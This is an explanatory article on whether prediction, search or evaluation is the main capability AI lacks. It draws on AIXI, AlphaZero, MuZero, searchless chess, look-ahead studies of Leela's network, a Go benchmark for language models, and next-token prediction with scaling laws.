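# Is prediction the main capability AI still lacks? World models, search, evaluation and the "looking under the streetlamp" critique

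## The dispute and its three components: prediction, search and evaluation

An AI system that has to choose an action or produce an answer can predict, search and evaluate. Prediction means assigning probabilities to what the system will observe next, given its past observations and, where relevant, its actions. Search means generating and exploring candidate actions, plans or answers before committing to one. Evaluation means judging how good a state, plan or answer is, using a reward, a learned estimate, an automatic checker or a person's judgement. A chess program predicts the position that follows each move, searches through many sequences of moves, and evaluates the resulting positions by scoring them.

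Researchers disagree about what most limits current AI. Several of the best-known point to prediction, and in particular to world models, which are internal representations of how an environment works that a system can use to predict the results of actions. Others think that large language models, the systems behind chatbots, already predict well but lack search, or a sound way of judging what they produce. Critics also charge that researchers work on prediction because it is easy to train and score, and eventually mistake it for what matters most.

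### World models or planning

The idea of a world model predates the term "artificial intelligence". Quanta Magazine's *‘World Models,’ an Old Idea in AI, Mount a Comeback* traces it to the Scottish psychologist Kenneth Craik, who suggested in 1943 that an organism carries a "small-scale model" of external reality in its head and uses it to try out alternatives and conclude which is best. In the late 1960s programmers built such models by hand, including one for SHRDLU, a program that answered questions about blocks on a table. Handmade models did not work in messier settings, and by the late 1980s the roboticist Rodney Brooks had given up on them, arguing that the world is its own best model. Neural networks revived the idea because they can learn an approximate model of their environment from experience.

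According to Quanta Magazine, Yann LeCun (then at Meta), Demis Hassabis of Google DeepMind and Yoshua Bengio of the Quebec institute Mila all believe that AI needs world models to be truly smart, scientific and safe. They disagree about how to get one. Google DeepMind and OpenAI expect a world model to form inside a network trained on enough video, simulation and text, while LeCun wants a new architecture. The Gradient's *AGI Is Not Multimodal* takes the same side, arguing that repairing a car or untying a knot requires intelligence "fundamentally situated in something like a physical world model". The computer scientist Stuart Russell told IBM's *Tech leaders eye world models as link to smarter AI* that the idea is not new, because AI has used world models since the 1950s and whole subfields depend on them. His remark doesn't address whether today's systems need better ones.

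Jacob Cannell, who has a startup that trades in computing power and writes about AI and the brain, divides an intelligent agent into five parts: a world model that learns by prediction, a planner that uses the model to sample possible futures, a utility function that defines what counts as good, a value function that estimates how much good will follow from a state, and an action function that picks high-value actions. Using a shorter version of this list, he judged GPT-4, the language model that OpenAI released in 2023, to be "mostly just a world model with a bit of critic". He thought the model still lacked planning, and he was impressed by how much it could do without it. He also attributed much of GPT-4's shortfall to hardware, because graphics chips greatly speed up the training of transformers, the network design behind language models, but not the generation of new experience.

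Jeremy Howard, a machine-learning researcher and teacher, made a similar diagnosis in remarks that Willison (2023) posted on his blog. Howard said one could see that language models were missing "this planning piece", and gave fairly simple graph problems as his example. Both men were talking about models of the GPT-4 generation, so their remarks can't establish what the models of 2026 lack.

This disagreement is partly factual, about whether a network that learns to predict text thereby forms a usable model of the world, and partly about what "world model" means. Craik's organism tries out alternatives on its small-scale model and picks the best, so anyone who asks for a world model in Craik's sense is also asking for some search and evaluation. If a new system with a "world model" plans better than a chatbot, the improvement may have come from prediction, search or evaluation.

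### The streetlamp

The "looking under the streetlamp" critique of AI research takes its name from an old joke. A policeman sees a drunk man searching for his keys under a streetlamp and helps him look. After a few minutes, the policeman asks whether he is sure he lost them here. The man says no, he lost them in the park, but this is where the light is. The joke goes back at least to the 1920s, and the philosopher Abraham Kaplan used it to criticize the social sciences in 1964.

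The streetlamp critique is the charge that a field studies what is easy to study and mistakes it for what matters most. Pretraining shows how the critique applies to AI. In this first stage of training, a language model learns to predict the next token (a word or piece of a word) in a large body of text. The text supplies the right answer at every step, which makes these predictions much easier to grade than a research plan.

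Gupta, of the Allen Institute, comes close to making the charge in *From Prediction to Action*. He counts outlining objects in images, transcribing speech and generating fluent paragraphs as proxy tasks, and says people wrongly assume that they stand for economic usefulness. He argues that useful work needs systems that act.

The streetlamp critique combines two claims that can be true separately. The first is that researchers work on what is tractable, and the second is that the capability AI lacks lies outside what they work on. A field might work on something because it is easy to measure, and that might also turn out to be the missing capability. Or it might choose prediction for good theoretical reasons and still be wrong about what its systems lack. The history of what researchers worked on, and why, is evidence about the first claim but very weak evidence about the second. Testing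 the second requires improving a component and measuring how performance changes.

*The Field of AI Alignment* applies the streetlamp critique to a neighbouring field, research on making AI systems do what people intend. It argues that most people in that field choose problems because they are easy, not because they are plausible bottlenecks to humanity's survival. A reader who replied sympathised with this description but rejected the verdict that the whole field had gone astray. The reader recalled that older specialists in language and vision had once complained that neural networks learned syntax without meaning, or lacked a world model, and so had made no real progress towards intelligence, yet the networks kept improving. This is only an analogy, but it does show that a suspicious motive for choosing problems is not enough to prove that a field is failing to make progress. Noam Chomsky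 drew a milder moral from the streetlamp joke, that science looks where the light is because it has no other choice.

### One formula with all three components

The cleanest statement of the three components is a definition of an ideal agent that nobody can build. Hutter (2012), in *One Decade of Universal Artificial Intelligence*, writes the agent, AIXI, in one line. AIXI interacts with an environment in cycles numbered 1 to *m*. In cycle *k* it takes an action *a*ₖ and receives an observation *o*ₖ and a reward *r*ₖ. It chooses its action by this rule:

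$$a_k := \arg\max_{a_k}\sum_{o_k r_k}\cdots\max_{a_m}\sum_{o_m r_m}\,[\,r_k+\cdots+r_m\,]\sum_{q:\,U(q,\,a_1..a_m)\,=\,o_1r_1..o_mr_m}2^{-\ell(q)}$$

The last sum, over *q*, is prediction. Each *q* is a computer program that serves as a hypothesis about the environment. The universal machine *U* runs it on a sequence of actions, and it outputs observations and rewards. The sum includes only programs that reproduce the whole sequence of observations and rewards. Each has weight 2 to the power −ℓ(*q*), where ℓ(*q*) is its length in bits, so one extra bit halves a program's weight and simple explanations dominate. AIXI learns only by dropping programs from the sum when a new observation contradicts them.

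The expression in square brackets is the evaluation component. It adds the rewards from the present cycle to the last. In chess, with a reward of +1 for a win, −1 for a loss and 0 at all other times, this sum is the result of the game.

The alternating max and Σ signs on the left represent the search component. AIXI considers every action it could take now, every observation and reward that could follow, every action it could take after that, and so on until its final step. Each max picks the best action at that step, and each Σ averages over what the environment might do.

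To see how the parts work together, suppose AIXI has one cycle left and only two programs fit the history. The first is 3 bits long, so its weight is 1/8, and under it the left button gives a reward of 1 and the right button gives 0. The second is 5 bits long, so its weight is 1/32, and under it the left button gives 0 and the right button gives 3. The left button scores 1 × 1/8 = 0.125 and the right scores 3 × 1/32 ≈ 0.094, so AIXI presses left. If the right button gave 5 under the second program, it would score about 0.156 and AIXI would press right, with the same predictions.

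Readers who take this formula as a description of intelligence will probably see prediction as the central problem, because the formula assumes away the difficulties of evaluation and search. AIXI receives its rewards from the environment and only has to add them up. Its search is exhaustive, and the definition ignores the computing time this would take. An agent with ten possible actions and ten possible responses per cycle, looking twenty cycles ahead, faces 10⁴⁰ branches. Only the predictor improves with experience. Hutter names planning alongside learning as one of AIXI's two key elements, and calls AIXI more a theory or formal definition than an algorithm. Cannell's 2015 essay *The Brain as a Universal Learning Machine* treats AIXI as one way of formalising its own central idea, but says that in practice it is "as dumb as a rock".

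Approximations of AIXI have to use computing time to search, like any other search program. The most powerful one Hutter describes combines a prediction method from data compression with a tree-search method that had done well in computer Go. It learned tic-tac-toe, a simplified poker and a version of Pacman by trial and error, without being given the rules.

### Where the division blurs

The components overlap even in AIXI's formula. Its programs must reproduce rewards as well as observations, so AIXI's evaluation relies partly on its own predictions.

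Prediction and evaluation overlap more in systems that learn a value function, an estimate of how much reward will follow from a given state. *Self-Predictive Universal AI* (Catt, Grau Moya et al., 2023) defines the value of a state as the expected sum of future rewards, with later rewards counting for less. This value is a forecast. When a chess program scores a position at 0.7, for example, it is also predicting how the game will end.

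Search can turn into prediction too. Catt and colleagues point out that pure planning is wasteful: in an unknown environment the agent must plan afresh after every observation, and it throws away the work of the step before. Their alternative agent, Self-AIXI, predicts its own behaviour instead. Like AIXI, it keeps a weighted mixture of hypotheses about the environment, written ξ. It also keeps a mixture ζ of hypotheses about its own policy, the rule that maps a situation to an action or to probabilities over actions. For each action *a* open to it after a history *h*, it computes the expected future reward, written *Q*, on the assumption that the environment will behave as ξ predicts and that the agent will go on behaving as ζ predicts. Then it takes the best:

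$$\pi_S(h) := \arg\max_{a}\,Q^{\zeta}_{\xi}(h,a)$$

The agent estimates that this action is at least as good as the one ζ predicted. The action enters the history, ζ learns to predict the slightly better behaviour, and the next choice improves on that. AIXI looks ahead through its whole lifetime at every move, while Self-AIXI looks one action ahead and accumulates improvements in its model of itself.

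Catt and colleagues proved that the expected difference in value between the two agents shrinks to zero over time, but not how long Self-AIXI takes to catch up. The proof assumes that the hypotheses in ζ include Self-AIXI's own policy. It also assumes a technical condition that they conjecture holds outside some exotic cases. In small experiments, an approximation of Self-AIXI beat an approximation of AIXI in three environments and matched it in the other two.

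The components also blur together in agents trained by reinforcement learning, which rewards a system for the outcomes of its actions instead of showing it the right answer. Many of these agents have no explicit world model, but *General agents need world models* cites growing evidence that they may form implicit ones and may even learn implicit planning algorithms. A diagram of a system's parts therefore does not show everything that happens inside its network.

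If "prediction" includes forecasting rewards and one's own actions, nearly everything an agent does is prediction, and the claim that AI most lacks prediction becomes uninformative. The terms "prediction", "search" and "evaluation" remain useful if they describe what a component does rather than how it learned to do it. A value function then counts as evaluation even though it learned by forecasting, and a network that proposes moves for a program to explore counts as part of search even though it learned by imitating earlier moves. Prediction also never covers everything, since Self-AIXI still has to compare its available actions and take the best one, and someone still has to decide what earns a reward.

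In *Are Prediction and Reward Relevant to Superintelligences?* (2012), Ben Goertzel, a researcher on general AI, raises a more basic doubt about building a theory of intelligence from prediction and reward. He accepts that both matter a great deal in human and animal life, but questions whether they characterise minds far above the human level. Such minds might not experience time as a linear flow, which would make prediction less central to them, and a fixation on reward might be a habit of young minds living in scarcity. He also cites Matt Mahoney's comment that evolution, humanity and the internet already exceed a human brain in knowledge and computing power, and that none of them seems intelligent because of prediction. Goertzel calls these thoughts speculative, and they do little to settle the dispute over present systems. They do count against treating AIXI's formula as proof that intelligence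 has just these parts.

### What a bottleneck is

A component is the bottleneck on a stated task if improving it, with the others held fixed, would raise performance most. The arithmetic of a simple system shows how much the choice of bottleneck depends on the details.

A system might combine a generator that proposes answers to a problem, and is right 5% of the time, with a checker that accepts or rejects each one. The system returns the first answer the checker accepts. If the generator is a language model, how often it is right depends mostly on what it learned by prediction. The number of tries is the amount of search, and the checker does the evaluation.

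With a perfect checker and 100 independent tries, the system fails only if all 100 proposals are wrong. The chance of that is 0.95¹⁰⁰, or about 0.6%. More search therefore raises the success rate from about 40% with ten tries to 99.4% with 100, at which point a better generator could add at most about 0.6 percentage points.

If the checker accepts every right answer but also 10% of the wrong ones, then out of 1,000 proposals it accepts all 50 right answers and 95 of the 950 wrong ones. Only 34.5% of the 145 accepted answers are right. Generating more proposals doesn't raise this percentage, because accepted right and wrong answers increase in the same proportion.

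| Generator right | Wrong answers the checker accepts | Chance that the system returns a right answer (100 tries) |
|---|---|---|
| 5% | none | 99.4% |
| 5% | 10% | 34.5% |
| 10% | 10% | 52.6% |
| 5% | 5% | 51.3% |
| 5% | 1% | 83.9% |
| 1 in a million | none | 0.01% |

Starting from the second row, doubling the generator's accuracy raises the result to 52.6%, and halving the checker's errors raises it to 51.3%. This small difference means little, because doubling accuracy and halving errors are not equal amounts of work. If engineers can cut the checker's errors tenfold by writing more tests, the result rises to about 84%. To match that with the old checker, the generator would have to be right about 34% of the time instead of 5%. In the last row, the checker is perfect and the search is as long as before, so only a better generator or vastly more tries would improve the result.

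The assumption that tries are independent also matters. A generator that is right 5% of the time might have a 5% chance on every problem, or it might always solve one problem in twenty and never solve the rest. Both average 5% on a single attempt, but more search helps only the first kind. The second still solves only 5% of problems after 100 tries with a perfect checker.

Which component AI lacks therefore depends on the task and the system's present state. A language model that writes code against a thorough test suite is near the top row of the table. When the same model proposes research ideas that nobody can check, it may be much further down, and more tries would mostly produce more wrong ideas that look right.

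## Chess and Go programs: the three components measured separately

The three components are easiest to measure in board games, because a programmer can change one and leave the others alone. For example, the same network can play with and without search, or the same search can run with a new way of scoring positions. Researchers report the difference in playing strength in Elo points, the units of the rating scale used in competitive chess. A player with a 200-point lead should win about 75% of games.

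### How AlphaZero chooses a move

AlphaZero, a Google DeepMind program, learned chess, Go and shogi (Japanese chess) by playing against itself. *Mastering Chess and Shogi by Self-Play with a General Reinforcement Learning Algorithm* (Silver, Hubert and colleagues, 2017) describes its neural network, which takes in a position and gives two outputs. The policy assigns a probability to each move, and the value estimates how the game will end, on a scale from −1 (a loss) through 0 (a draw) to 1 (a win).

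Before each move, AlphaZero runs hundreds of simulations. Each one starts from the current position and follows moves through a search tree until it reaches a position that is not yet in the tree. The network evaluates that position once, producing a value and a policy, which assigns probabilities to the possible next moves. AlphaZero includes the value in the running average of every move on the path. When the simulations end, it plays the first move they chose most often.

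At each step of a simulation, the program picks a move by a rule that AlphaZero inherited from AlphaGo Zero, its Go-only predecessor. Silver, Schrittwieser and colleagues (2017) give the rule in *Mastering the Game of Go without Human Knowledge*:

$$a=\arg\max_a\left[\,Q(s,a)+c\,P(s,a)\,\frac{\sqrt{\sum_b N(s,b)}}{1+N(s,a)}\,\right]$$

*P*(*s*,*a*) is the probability that the policy gives to move *a* in position *s*. *N*(*s*,*a*) is the number of simulations that have taken that move, and *Q*(*s*,*a*) is the average value of the positions they reached. The constant *c* sets how much the program explores. The second term is a bonus that is larger for moves with a high policy probability and shrinks as more simulations take the move.

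Suppose that a position has two moves, *c* is 1, and the program has run 16 simulations:

| Move | Policy *P* | Visits *N* | Average value *Q* | Bonus | Total |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | 0.6 | 12 | 0.10 | 0.18 | 0.28 |
| B | 0.4 | 4 | 0.05 | 0.32 | 0.37 |

The next simulation takes B, although A has the better average so far. If the simulation reaches a position worth 0.55 to the player choosing the move, B's average rises to 0.15 and its total to 0.42, and the search tries B again. If the position is worth −0.70, B's average falls to −0.10 and its total to 0.17, and the search goes back to A. The policy therefore matters most at the start, and the value function gradually outweighs it.

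Training then pulls the network towards the results of the search by minimising

$$l=(z-v)^2-\boldsymbol{\pi}^{\top}\log\mathbf{p}+c\lVert\theta\rVert^2$$

Here *z* is the actual result of the game and *v* the value the network predicted. The vector **π** holds each move's share of the simulations, and **p** holds the policy's probabilities. The last term keeps the network's weights θ small. The policy learns to predict which moves the search will simulate most, and the improved policy then makes the search better. Self-AIXI improves in much the same way, by learning to predict its own slightly better behaviour.

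### The same network with and without search

Silver and colleagues also entered AlphaGo Zero's raw network in a tournament as a separate player, which chose the move with the highest policy probability. It got an Elo rating of 3,055, while AlphaGo Zero with five seconds of search per move got 5,185. If the Elo formula holds over a gap this wide, the raw network would win about one game in 200,000 against the full program. The raw network was also slightly weaker than the 2015 version of AlphaGo, which had a worse network but used search.

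This is the best-known measurement of what search adds to a fixed network, but it doesn't show how strong a network can get without any search. The raw network learned its policy from 29 million games in which a search chose every move, so some of its 3,055 points came from search during training.

The same researchers also kept the search fixed and changed the network. Switching to a residual network, a newer design, raised the program's rating by over 600 points. Merging the separate policy and value networks into one added about 600 more. These gains and the 2,130 points from search don't show which component matters more, because removing search altogether is a much bigger change than redesigning a network.

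Merging the networks made the program stronger but slightly less accurate at predicting moves. A second comparison gave a similar result. The team trained a network to predict the moves of human experts, which it did with record accuracy. AlphaGo Zero predicted those moves less well, yet it was beating the human-trained player within 24 hours of starting to train. This supports the streetlamp critique on a small scale, because accuracy at predicting expert moves is easy to measure and a researcher who optimised it would have picked the weaker player.

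*Modular Discovery of General Game-Playing Algorithms with Large Language Models* (2026) varied both search and evaluation in chess. It tested a network trained by reinforcement learning and an evolved heuristic, or rule of thumb, each with and without tree search. Search strengthened both, but what guided the search also made a large difference. When both used the same kind of search, the network scored on average only 9% to 19% against the heuristic, depending on the setting.

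### Known rules and learned rules

In all these experiments, prediction was solved in advance. AlphaZero's programmers gave it the rules, which it used to work out the position after each move, recognise the end of a game and score it. A better model of how chess pieces move couldn't have improved AlphaZero, because the rules already specified this exactly. The rules don't determine what an opponent will play, but the search handles this by choosing moves for both sides.

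MuZero, a later Google DeepMind program, had to learn such a model. Schrittwieser, Antonoglou and colleagues (2019), in *Mastering Atari, Go, Chess and Shogi by Planning with a Learned Model*, divide it into three functions. The first turns the board or screen into a hidden state, which is a list of numbers. The second takes a hidden state and a possible action, and produces the next hidden state and the immediate reward. The third computes a policy and a value from any hidden state. MuZero can therefore search through simulated moves without being given the rules.

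Training only requires the predicted reward, value and policy to match what happened in play or what the search recommended. The hidden state doesn't have to reproduce the board or resemble the real state of the game in any other way. The model is therefore a world model in a narrow sense, since it predicts only the consequences that matter for choosing between actions.

MuZero matched AlphaZero in chess and shogi and slightly exceeded it in Go. In Go tests with different thinking times, MuZero's learned model kept up with AlphaZero's perfect model even when both programs searched for ten seconds, although MuZero had learned with searches of about 0.1 seconds. Replacing the learned model with the true rules did not improve play, so prediction was not the bottleneck in Go.

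In Atari video games, by contrast, extra search during play helped MuZero only a little and stopped helping at around 100 simulations per move, although MuZero set a record across 57 games. Schrittwieser and colleagues suggest that its model of these games may have been less accurate, in which case prediction limited what search could do. They also note that the policy played well with a single simulation, so it may already have learned most of what search could add. The experiment doesn't show which of these bottlenecks limited the gains from search.

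Search also helped MuZero learn. In Ms. Pacman, the team replaced MuZero's training method with one that used no model and no search. The new version learned more slowly and ended with a much lower score. MuZero learned an effective policy even with only six simulations per move, fewer than the number of available actions.

### Paying for strength in training, search or evaluation

If a network can learn the results of search, designers can choose how to divide computing power between training and search. Jones (2021), in *Scaling Scaling Laws with Board Games*, measured this tradeoff in Hex, a game in which two players each try to connect opposite sides of a board. He trained about 200 AlphaZero-style agents on boards from 3×3 to 9×9, then varied the search tree from 1 to 512 positions for agents trained on the largest board. An agent trained with ten times the computing power needed only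 about one-fifteenth as much search to play equally well, for example a tree of about 34 positions instead of 512.

Jones had expected improving play to take much less computing power at playing time than in training. He explains that the exchange is nearly equal because a search has to solve only the current position, while training has to improve play in every position that could arise. Training can replace search only until the search tree has shrunk to one position. *AlphaZero Neural Scaling and Zipf's Law* (2024) notes in its account of earlier work that strength grew with training compute in a similar way in Connect Four and Pentago. All these games are simpler than chess or Go, so the factor of 15 may not hold elsewhere. But the finding complicates any claim that a system "lacks search", because more training would have fixed the same weakness within the range Jones tested.

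The developers of Stockfish, an open-source chess program, changed how it evaluates positions but largely kept its search algorithm. Stockfish originally scored a position by adding up handwritten features such as material, pawn structure and king safety, each with its own weight. It combined this with alpha-beta search, which skips branches that cannot affect the choice of move. According to *Latent Planning via Embedding Arithmetic* (2025), the chess mastery of the people who designed the evaluation became the limiting factor in such programs. Stockfish's developers later adopted a small neural network that scores positions quickly.

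Stockfish is still gaining from better evaluation. *The Future of AI* puts Stockfish 18, released in January 2026 with a redesigned evaluation network, 46 Elo points above version 17. The new release also adjusts evaluations during the search, so the network may not account for all 46 points. Version 17 already had a learned evaluation, so this figure measures a refinement of learned evaluation rather than the original switch to it.

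AlphaZero's 2017 match against the older, handwritten Stockfish also shows why changing one component at a time can mislead. AlphaZero won 28 of the 100 games and drew the other 72, while examining about 80,000 positions a second to Stockfish's 70 million. It differed from Stockfish in both search and evaluation. Silver and colleagues point out that chess programs combining AlphaZero's kind of search with traditional methods had been much weaker than alpha-beta programs, and that alpha-beta programs with neural networks hadn't been able to compete with faster handwritten evaluation. An engineer who tested each change alone would have rejected both, although they worked very well together.

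### Chess without search

Ruoss, Delétang and colleagues (2024), in *Grandmaster-Level Chess Without Search*, went furthest in removing search from play. They took the positions from 10 million chess games and had Stockfish 16 estimate the chance of winning after each move, with 50 milliseconds of search per estimate. They trained a transformer with 270 million parameters to predict these estimates. It plays the legal move it rates highest.

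The system reached a rating of 2895 in fast games against people on Lichess, an online chess site. This seems to show that evaluation can account for nearly all of a program's playing strength. However, *Beyond Search-Imitation* (2026) reports that the same system rated only 2299 in a tournament among chess programs, and therefore describes its level as "master" rather than "grandmaster".

A reply titled *Skepticism About DeepMind's "Grandmaster-Level" Chess Without Search* made the more basic objection that the network had learned by imitating an oracle with Stockfish's ability at 50 milliseconds per move, rather than by watching strong players. The reply also questioned how strong the system was, but its author withdrew that doubt after the researchers pointed to unpublished results.

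Stockfish still did the searching that produced the labels before training, and the network stored the results. The experiment shows that a system can play very well with almost no search during play, looking only one move ahead, but it doesn't show that anyone could have produced such good evaluations without search. *Beyond Search-Imitation* reports the same dependence in the strongest searchless network of 2026, whose policy learned to match how often a tree search visited each move. The paper argues that copying a search is poor preparation for playing without one, and describes further training to correct this.

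Programs that search still top the rating lists. *How Reasoning Evolves from Post-Training Data* (2026) gives April 2026 ratings of 3652 for Stockfish and 3444 for Leela Chess Zero, an open-source program built on AlphaZero's method. These ratings come from a different pool of opponents than the 2895 rating, so the gap doesn't measure what search adds.

### Does Leela's network look ahead?

A network that plays without an explicit search might still do something like a search internally. *Evidence of Learned Look-Ahead in a Chess-Playing Neural Network* (Jenner, Kapur and colleagues, 2024) looks for this in Leela's policy network, run by itself on puzzles that a much weaker network failed to solve.

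One method was activation patching. The researchers ran the network on a puzzle and a slightly altered version, copied the internal activity for one square from the altered run into the original, and measured how much the network's choice changed. The square where the player's second move would land often had an unusually large effect. In one puzzle, White gives up a knight on g6, Black has to capture it, and White mates with a rook on h4. In such a case, the important square is h4, even though the network is only choosing the knight move. A simple classifier trained on the network's activity also predicted the player's second move with 92% accuracy.

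A few months later, p.b. (2024) replied on the forum LessWrong with *Evidence against Learned Search in a Chess-Playing Neural Network*, arguing that Leela might only have learned patterns that span several moves. For example, a network could recognise that a sacrifice usually works when a rook can reach h4, without calculating the moves that follow. To test this, p.b. collected 1,895 composed chess problems with exactly one winning move and compared the network's chosen move with its estimate of who was winning.

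The network found the first move in slightly more than half of the problems. But it gave White only about a 40% chance of winning in those it solved, against 30% in those it failed, and it solved long mates more often than short ones. A player who had calculated the mate should have been confident of winning and found short mates easier. p.b. concluded that calculation isn't a substantial part of the network's skill, but accepted that it might contribute occasionally.

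Jenner answered that many of these problems were probably too hard for the network, which had found natural-looking first moves without understanding them. He also thought it plausible that only a small part of Leela's strength comes from look-ahead. The two sides disagreed less than the titles of their papers suggest, since Jenner's paper had claimed that the network looks ahead along one line of play, not that it compares several.

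Later work strengthened the case for look-ahead. Cruz (2025), in *Understanding the learned look-ahead behavior of chess neural networks*, found traces of moves up to the seventh in a sequence, though the signal for the seventh was weak. When he disrupted the squares that mattered for one winning line, the network often switched to another, which is evidence that it considers alternatives.

In *The Algorithm Is Not the Behavior*, Sandmann, Lapuschkin and Samek (2025) identified the move that Leela's network favoured at each layer. In 8,648 puzzles, an intermediate layer favoured the right move but the final output was wrong, although the look-ahead seemed to be working normally. Most of these solutions involved a sacrifice, which the last layers tended to replace with a quieter move. Reducing the network's preference for safety recovered 71.7% of the lost solutions.

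In 97% of these puzzles, Leela's value output rated the position after the right move above the position after the move the network chose. A one-move search comparing these positions by value would have preferred the right move. Leela's evaluation was good enough in these positions, but its policy didn't reflect it. Even a network that looks ahead internally can therefore benefit from an explicit search.

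### From chess engines to language models

McLaughlin (2024), who had worked on Leela, argued in *AI Search: The Bitter-er Lesson* that language models were in the position Leela had been in when it lost its lead to Stockfish. Leela had overtaken Stockfish in 2019 because it had learned to judge positions better than people could program a computer to. Its team then trained larger and larger networks, but lost to Stockfish again because, McLaughlin wrote, "Stockfish had better search." He argued that letting language models search, or think for longer, might overturn the field's expectations about scale and allow AI to start doing AI research without waiting for much bigger computers.

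Stockfish's return is weaker evidence for search than it looks, because Stockfish had also adopted a learned evaluation by then. Jones's trade-off between search and training is stronger evidence, since it shows that more search can replace a great deal of training, though only in a game with a good value function.

*The Bitter-Er Lesson: Search and AI*, a summary of the discussion, explains the main objection to the essay, which is that search is only as effective as the value function behind it. Chess has excellent value functions, but nobody has a general one for the tasks people give to language models. The objection is weaker for mathematics and programming, which have automatic checkers. Companies have since trained reasoning models that do much better on such problems when they work longer.

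*Reasoning is not search*, another post by p.b., argues that people don't search this way at all. Its example is a winning combination from one of p.b.'s own games. At each step, p.b. worked out what a move had to achieve, such as stopping the queen from defending a certain square, and then looked for a move that did it. This required searching very few alternatives. A commenter replied that alpha-beta search also stops early once it finds a good move. p.b. answered that people use structure specific to the problem, sometimes structure they have never met before, and that no existing search method does anything comparable. One game is weak evidence about human reasoning, but the post does identify a kind of search that measurements of these programs' tree search don't cover.

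Bai, Ma and colleagues (2026) tested how language models search in *TsuGO*, a benchmark of Go life-and-death problems, in which the player has to find the move that saves or kills a group of stones. They gave each model 600 problems in two versions, one where it chose between four possible first moves and one where it had to find the move on the open board. For comparison, they ran two Go programs, an unguided tree search and KataGo, whose search uses a neural network. The table gives the percentage of correct first moves.

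| Solver | Easy, four options | Easy, open board | Hard, four options | Hard, open board |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gemini 3.1 Pro | 80 | 65 | 33 | 19 |
| Kimi K2.5 | 52 | 27.8 | 34 | 4.4 |
| Unguided search | 33 | 5 | 22 | 1 |
| KataGo | 97 | 49 | 58 | 43 |

Bai and colleagues conclude that the models recognise good moves but can't organise a search for them, and that even the best models perform far worse than KataGo. The table only partly supports this, because Gemini 3.1 Pro beat KataGo on the easy problems with an open board. KataGo's score fell by half on those problems, possibly because it learned to win whole games and may choose moves that gain more elsewhere on the board.

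Guessing also explains some of the drop between the two versions. A model that knows the answer to 36% of the easy problems and guesses the rest would score 52% with four options, as Kimi did. On the open board, where guessing hardly ever works, the same model would score about 36%. Kimi scored 27.8%, so having to find the move unaided accounts for about 8 of the 24 percentage points it lost.

The benchmark's measure of search has a similar weakness. The researchers turned each model's written reasoning into a tree and calculated a "search efficiency" score. Half of the score depends on how little effort the model spends on wrong moves, and the other half on how early it comes up with the right one. A model with good intuition for Go can therefore score well without searching much. In the failed attempts the researchers read, models misread coordinates, lost track of stones, lacked Go knowledge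 and left replies unchecked, as well as organising their search badly. The researchers call this a combined bottleneck, which seems right, because language models also lose track of the board in chess, and more search doesn't help a model that is analysing the wrong position.

### What carries over from games

Chess and Go programs show that search can bring out skill in a trained network that its first answer doesn't reveal. They also show that a system can learn from its own searches, so that an improvement in one component later appears in another. Both results can hold outside chess and Go, but they depend on conditions that board games meet unusually well.

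The rules of chess and Go are known. MuZero was not given them, but it learned its model by playing an enormous number of games in which a computer applied the rules correctly every time. If a model's predictions are wrong, a deeper search will compare futures that could never happen.

Games also end in an indisputable result, and AlphaZero's value function learned from the results of 44 million chess games. An evaluation learned from vaguer judgements will contain more errors, and search can make these worse. Silver and colleagues warn that alpha-beta search carries the largest errors in a neural network's evaluation up to the move it chooses, because the position with the best score may be the one with the largest error. AlphaZero's search averages the evaluations of many positions, so errors tend to cancel out. Averaging helps much less if the errors are all in the same direction, as when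 a judge consistently prefers plans that sound impressive.

Finally, chess and Go programs can simulate games quickly. AlphaZero played its 44 million chess training games in nine hours, on thousands of specialised chips, and needed about 40 milliseconds to run the 800 simulations for each move. A program that writes software can test its code almost as easily. But a robot has to wait for real objects to move, and a laboratory may need months to test one idea.

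## Next-token prediction: did research follow what was easy to measure?

Unlike games, most uses of language have no undisputed result to learn from, so companies trained language models mainly to predict the next token of existing text. The first half of the streetlamp critique is the claim that researchers chose this task because it was easy.

### Why next-token prediction is tractable

A language model reads some text and gives every token in its vocabulary a probability of coming next. Its score, the log-loss, depends only on the probability it gave to the token that actually came next:

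$$L=-\frac{1}{T}\sum_{t=1}^{T}\log_2 p(x_t\mid x_1,\ldots,x_{t-1})$$

Here *T* is the number of tokens in the text and *x*ₜ is the token at position *t*. With logarithms to base 2, the loss comes out in bits, and lower is better. Two lines of text are enough for an example:

| Text so far | Next token | Probability the model gave it | Loss |
|---|---|---|---|
| The capital of France is | Paris | 0.8 | 0.32 bits |
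| My favourite city is | Paris | 0.05 | 4.32 bits |

The average loss is 2.32 bits. A better model could bring the first loss close to zero, but not the second, because nothing in the text shows which city the writer prefers.

The text supplies the right answer for every token, so a book of 100,000 tokens provides about 100,000 graded predictions without human labeling. In a November 2025 interview, Patel's *Ilya Sutskever*, OpenAI co-founder Ilya Sutskever contrasted this with the simplest kind of reinforcement learning, in which a model may take thousands of steps before it gets a grade and learns nothing until then.

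The loss also reflects small improvements. If a model raises the probability of the right token from 1% to 2%, its loss on that token falls by one bit. A test that only marked the model's top answer right or wrong would probably show no change. Yann LeCun gives another reason in LeCun and Manyika's *Learning Abstractions* (2026): a vocabulary is finite, so a network can assign a probability to every possible next word. Nobody knows how to do this for every possible next frame of a video.

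Finally, the loss falls predictably as models grow. Lourie, Cho and colleagues (2026), in *Small-Scale Experiments*, give the most widely used formula for this, known as a scaling law. With *N* for the number of parameters (the adjustable numbers in the network) and *D* for the number of training tokens, it reads:

$$L(N,D)=E+\frac{A}{N^{\alpha}}+\frac{B}{D^{\beta}}$$

*E* is the loss that would remain however large the model and its training text became. Researchers estimate *E* and the other constants from experiments. If α and β were both 1/3, for example, eight times as many parameters would halve the second term, and eight times as much text would halve the third. The computation needed for training grows with *N* × *D*, so halving both terms would take 64 times as much.

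Scaling up pretraining is expensive, but a company can estimate the results before it spends the money. Sutskever called pretraining "a very low-risk way of investing your resources", whereas a company that pays for research can't know whether its researchers will find anything. He added that companies didn't have to think hard about which text to use, because they used all of it. He described the years from about 2020 to 2025 as an "age of scaling", when companies scaled up pretraining.

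Scaling laws are harder to measure than this account suggests. The two most influential studies contradicted each other on whether models should grow faster than their training data, and early language models had too little training as a result. Lourie and colleagues found that the law appears in small models only after researchers carefully tune training settings such as the learning rate. They saw no usable law when they tried 4 or 16 combinations of settings per model size. With 64, the law was clear but imprecise, and they needed 256 to measure it accurately.

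### Compression and the Hutter Prize

Predicting text well is equivalent to compressing it well. If a model gives a token probability *p*, a compression program can store that token in about −log₂ *p* bits. To unpack the file, the program runs the same model again and uses its predictions and the stored bits to recover each token. The total log-loss on a text is therefore almost exactly the length of the compressed file. In the table above, "Paris" would take about a third of a bit in the first line and more than four bits in the second.

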